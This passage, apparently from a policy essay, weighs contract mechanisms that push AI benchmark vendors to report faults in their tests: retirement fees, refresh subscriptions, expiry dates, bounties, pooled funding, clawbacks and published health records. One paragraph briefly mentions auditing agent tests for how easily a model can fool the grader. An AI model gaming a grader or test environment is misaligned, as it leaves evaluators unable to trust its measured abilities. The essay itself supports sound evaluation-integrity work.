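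In *When and How to Reward Bad News*, Kuvalekar and Ravi (2018) study the risk that somebody paid for bad news will spend too much time looking for it. In their model, the employer should either pay nothing for bad news or pay as much for it as for good news. Paying for it can be worthwhile if the project looked promising at the start, but not if it looked poor. They acknowledge that people might also invent bad news or sabotage a project, but leave this out of their model.

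That suggests limiting retirement fees to tests that passed an independent review before launch. The review could include a check that models still have room to improve. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that leading models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new test, and calls a test already dead if the best model starts at 80%. But a low starting score does not prove that a test is good, so reviewers also need to check the answers. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Results* reports that leading models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly, but some of the official answers later turned out to be wrong. The test was designed to stump AI models, and its owners had offered $500,000 in prizes for the best questions.

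A minimum service life would stop vendors from collecting fees on a series of careless tests. The contract might require independent customers to have used the test for at least 12 months. But a vendor that finds a fault in month ten could stay quiet for two months to qualify. To discourage this, the funder could cancel the fee if the vendor's records show it knew about the fault for more than 30 days before reporting it. A vendor that reports a fault before the 12 months are up would get no fee, but the contract could spare it any penalty. Levitt and Snyder cite research by Kaplow and Shavell showing that the right mix of penalties for reported and detected violations can lead companies to report their own.

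The funder should also choose an independent reviewer to confirm the failure, and pay the reviewer the same amount whatever the verdict. The reviewer would see the questions and the vendor's records, and decide whether the fault was serious and whether the vendor had caused it. The funder should pay little or nothing for a report of saturation, because anyone can see saturation from the scores.

The funder could also keep scoring models on the old test for a few months while customers move to a new one. If the old test still separates good models from bad ones, the vendor probably retired it too early. In Levitt and Snyder's model, early warning does not weaken the incentive to work hard as long as the employer can still see how the project turns out.

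### Subscriptions that pay for new questions

Under a refresh subscription, customers pay for a test that stays useful rather than for a fixed set of 500 questions. The vendor has to supply new questions when the old ones stop working. Artificial Analysis and some data companies already offer something similar.

The vendor's choice depends heavily on the cost of the refresh. If the vendor keeps every customer, the break-even chance of exposure is 5% for the $0.4 million refresh in the earlier example and 20% for a $1.6 million one. At $2.5 million it is back at 31%, because the refresh then costs as much as losing the customers. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, expect these costs to rise faster and faster. As models improve, only questions near the limit of their ability can distinguish the best ones, and few experts can write such questions.

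Esposito and Zhang support this with pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. They earned more per hour there than in their main jobs, and this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. But micro1 benefits if people believe expert work is scarce, and pay differences at a single point in time do not show that the cost of writing a test is rising.

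In Esposito and Zhang's model, a vendor may also fail to refresh a test that is worth refreshing, because researchers and regulators rely on public scores without paying for them. Suppose a $0.4 million refresh is worth $1.0 million in total to everyone who uses the scores, but the vendor can collect only 30% of that. The vendor would lose $0.1 million on the refresh. Subscriptions increase the share that the vendor collects. For tests that the market would neglect, they propose public funding.

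A vendor could cheat on a refresh subscription by supplying near-copies of old questions. It could also drop faulty questions without telling subscribers that their earlier scores were wrong. Customers could protect themselves by paying only for questions that pass an outside check and by requiring a public correction whenever the vendor drops a faulty question.

### Expiry dates

A test with an expiry date stops being valid unless its owner renews it. The bookkeeping vendor might be allowed to sell its test as current for 12 months and then need a new independent audit. The vendor would pay for the audit and probably pass some of the cost on to customers.

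This gives the vendor a reason to look for faults, which a moderate retirement fee does not. If the test expires halfway through the period in which it would have earned $3.0 million, never auditing is worth at most $1.5 million, less than the $1.80 million from an honest audit. The vendor can still delay the audit until just before the test expires, so a shorter time to expiry reveals faults sooner but costs more in audits.

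Professional bodies already issue qualifications that expire. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gives the example of a privacy qualification that must be renewed every two years, and proposes regular reviews of organisations that evaluate AI, with the power to revoke their status. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend that owners write a deprecation plan when they create a test, and Akhtar and colleagues want the criteria for revising or retiring the test set at the same stage. An expiry date that only a new audit can extend would make such a plan binding, but this remains a proposal. SPEC retires its processor tests on a published timetable, but does not offer renewal through an audit.

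Auditors of tests for AI agents could start from the checklist in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026). It covers how well a test isolates the model, what the model has permission to change, and how easily the model can fool the grader. It also includes a recommendation that the owner attack the test before release. The checklist is mainly about cheating, so auditors would also have to check for errors in the answer key, contamination and saturation.

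A vendor might look for a lenient auditor, which a third party could prevent by choosing the auditor itself. A vendor might also sell the same questions under a new name to get a later expiry date, which the third party could prevent by treating tests that share most of their questions as one test. Customers might also assume that a test is sound because it hasn't expired. FrontierMath Tier 4 became saturated only 14 months after launch, so a test could pass an annual audit and become useless well before the next one. The contract could therefore make a test expire early if its saturation index passes an agreed level.

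### Bounties for finding faults

A bounty pays the first person to prove that a test has a serious fault, which mainly increases the chance of exposure. Suppose a fund offers $20,000 and gives a group of accountants confidential access to the bookkeeping questions. If this raises the chance of a recheck from 10% to 40%, the chance of exposure rises from 7% to 28%. Silence is then worth $0.76 million to the vendor instead of $2.44 million, which is still slightly more than the $0.5 million from disclosure. Adding the $1 million retirement fee raises the value of disclosure to $1.5 million, making it the better choice.

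The bounty could also be open to the test's owner, which would lose the money if somebody else reported the fault first. A $20,000 bounty is trivial for a vendor with $2.5 million at stake, but it would matter much more to a university team with no money for maintenance, or to an employee whose managers want to keep a fault quiet. An outside fund would have to pay, since an owner gains nothing by paying itself. The fund would need to rule out errors planted by the owner and tips that staff passed to friends for a share of the bounty.

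The owners of Humanity's Last Exam ran a bounty that ended in March 2025. According to Scale AI's terms, the owners alone decided whether a report was valid and how much to pay. They barred their own employees, contractors and affiliates from taking part. They also disqualified anyone who posted an error publicly, but promised to publish a list of the reports under review and those that earned a reward. Some confidentiality is reasonable because a public report can leak a question, but an owner with these powers can also delay or reject embarrassing reports. Four months after the bounty closed, FutureHouse's audit showed that many doubtful answers remained in the test.

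AI developers also run bounties, but many focus on traditional security flaws and some are open only by invitation (*FLARE-AI*, 2026). In psychology, the University of Bern's *ERROR* project pays investigators a base fee to check published research, plus a bonus that depends on how serious the errors are. In *Bug Bounty Program*, Arslan offers to pay for errors found in the researcher's own work. An earlier anonymous form had brought in only one report, which led to a published correction.

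*Bounty Hunters for Science* (Said, 2025) proposes that the US government pay people who expose serious problems in research it has funded, with larger rewards for those who risk their careers. The paper notes that investors betting against a drug company paid for work that uncovered doctored images in Alzheimer's research. Most AI tests have no such investors, so a fund would have to provide the reward.

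### Pooled funding and assigned evaluators

Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent administrator could choose and pay the evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* explains that many evaluators are small and can easily become dependent on the companies they evaluate. With a pooled fund, an evaluator would not lose its next contract by annoying one developer.

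The fund could also pay test vendors and keep giving work to those that report faults in their own tests. Suppose the bookkeeping vendor would lose $2.5 million by disclosing, and $1.5 million of that comes from the fund. If the fund keeps paying, disclosure is worth $2.0 million to the vendor, and it is more profitable than staying silent once the chance of exposure is above 12.5%.

*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a funding system for evaluators of AI models. The law would require developers to contribute, but neither they nor the evaluators would help govern the administrator. Part of the money would go into a reserve for replication and retesting, which neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto. Evaluators would have a duty to say when no reliable method exists for answering a question. Apollo Research did something similar voluntarily when it declined to give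 a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

The proposal draws on several existing arrangements, none of which matches it exactly:

| Arrangement | What it has in common with the proposal | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Companies have to pay a fee set by rules | The fee funds the body that oversees auditors, not the audits |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority's reviews | The regulator can appoint the reviewer and make the firm pay | Each firm pays for its own review |
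| Meta's Oversight Board | A trust separates Meta from the board, starting with $130 million over six years | The trust relies on Meta for more money |
| Health Effects Institute | Government and carmakers share the cost of air-pollution research, and independent committees review it | It does research and does not certify products |

The Gujarat experiment tested a common fund only in combination with other changes, so it is not evidence that pooling alone would work.

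Support for the idea is growing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, and for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic's policy framework backs pooled funding. The Federation of American Scientists, which published Said's proposal, published another in September 2026 for a clearinghouse that would assign auditors to audits.

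A pooled fund shifts power to its administrator, whom developers may lobby and evaluators may try to please. An evaluator might hesitate to admit that its test had failed if it expected the administrator to respond by giving the next contract to a competitor. The fund would need to publish how it assigns work and count prompt admissions in an evaluator's favour. Few organisations can test leading models, so the fund might also have little choice of evaluator.

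### Refunds for hidden faults

Under a clawback, a vendor that knew about a fault and hid it must repay money it earned from the test. Suppose the bookkeeping vendor would have to repay the full $3.0 million. Exposure would then cost it $11 million instead of $8 million, and it would do better financially by disclosing the fault if the chance of exposure were above 2.5/11, or about 23%. The table combines the clawback with the retirement fee and the bounty.

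| Contract | Disclosure pays above | Secret test, 7% chance of exposure | Secret test with bounty, 28% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fee or clawback | 31% | Stays silent | Stays silent |
| $1 million retirement fee | 19% | Stays silent | Discloses |
| $3 million clawback | 23% | Stays silent | Discloses |
| Fee and clawback | 14% | Stays silent | Discloses |

For a secret test, changing the payments achieves little unless someone outside the vendor can also see the questions. If the chance of exposure is 7%, a clawback would have to be almost $28 million to work on its own, and many vendors could not pay that much. Customers could hold back part of each payment for a year so that at least some money would be available.

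The vendor should pay the refund into a fund for audits and bounties rather than to the buyers because, as Dye showed, buyers who expect compensation may pay more for a silent seller's product. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, modeled companies that risk lawsuits for hiding bad news and found that this risk also discourages them from announcing good news. Buyers who trust a clawback might likewise take silence as reassurance, and the vendor would have less reason to publish a clean audit. But Marinovic and Varas also conclude that stricter laws can be an efficient way to get information out.

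A clawback for known faults gives vendors another reason not to look for them. To counter this, the contract could also apply the clawback to any vendor that skipped a required audit. An extra penalty of about $5.1 million for an unaudited fault would make an honest audit the better choice for the public test, but it would not be enough for the secret test, so that audit has to be compulsory.

Proving that a vendor knew about a fault is also hard. Employees are the best witnesses, and Said describes a way to reward them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10–30% of the resulting fines. The same share of a $3 million clawback would be $300,000 to $900,000, enough to matter to someone who may lose their job for speaking up. Shareholder lawsuits already penalise companies for hiding bad news, but clawbacks in AI testing contracts are still a proposal.

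### A published health statistic

Each test could carry a short public record of its condition. For the bookkeeping test, the record might contain:

- the test's age and the date of its last major update
- how many answers an independent accountant has checked, when, and how many were wrong
- the saturation index, with the scores behind it
- known leaks and the date of the last search for contamination

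Like Ganhotra's audit trail, a public record of a test's checks would show customers whether the vendor had ever checked it. It would also cost little compared with the other mechanisms. Esposito and Zhang propose a version that would require companies using test scores to show regulatory compliance to disclose the test's age, saturation and contamination checks. A "benchmark observatory" would track this information across many tests. Esposito and Zhang would keep the questions secret. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis already publish version histories, but no owner appears to publish a full record of this kind.

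A single number would be a misleading basis for declaring a test obsolete. Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index cannot detect wrong answers, and the band it assigns to a test depends on the settings. When they used the full number of questions instead of its square root, only 18.3% of the 60 tests stayed in the same band. The order of the tests changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore more useful for comparing tests, or for following one test over time, than for setting a strict limit.

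A vendor could also manipulate the index by leaving models off its leaderboard. Suppose the eight best models score 90%, 89%, 88%, 87%, 86%, 74%, 72% and 70% on the bookkeeping test. The index is 0.84, which is high. If the vendor leaves out the models with 89%, 88% and 87%, the fifth-best score becomes 70% and the index drops to 0.05. An outside body should therefore choose the models and calculate the index.

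### Credit in grants and publications

Refunds and subscriptions hardly affect university teams, but publications and grants could reward them for maintaining their tests honestly. A conference could accept retirement reports as citable papers. A grant-maker could hold back the last 10% of a grant until the team had reported on the condition of its test. These are proposals, although Scale AI's researchers did publish a paper on repairing SWE-Bench Pro.

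Researchers could exploit a reward for retirement reports by publishing a careless benchmark one year and a paper on its faults the next, getting two publications from one bad test. A conference could discourage this by accepting a retirement report only if other groups had used the test. It could also ask when the researchers first learned of the fault, and require them to credit any outsider who found it.

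The ERROR project avoids rewarding bad work by paying authors more when their research holds up. Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports that authors receive 250 Swiss francs for taking part and another 250 if reviewers find only minor errors or none. A grant-maker could similarly pay a team for allowing an independent check of its benchmark, whatever the result, and pay a larger sum if the benchmark passes.
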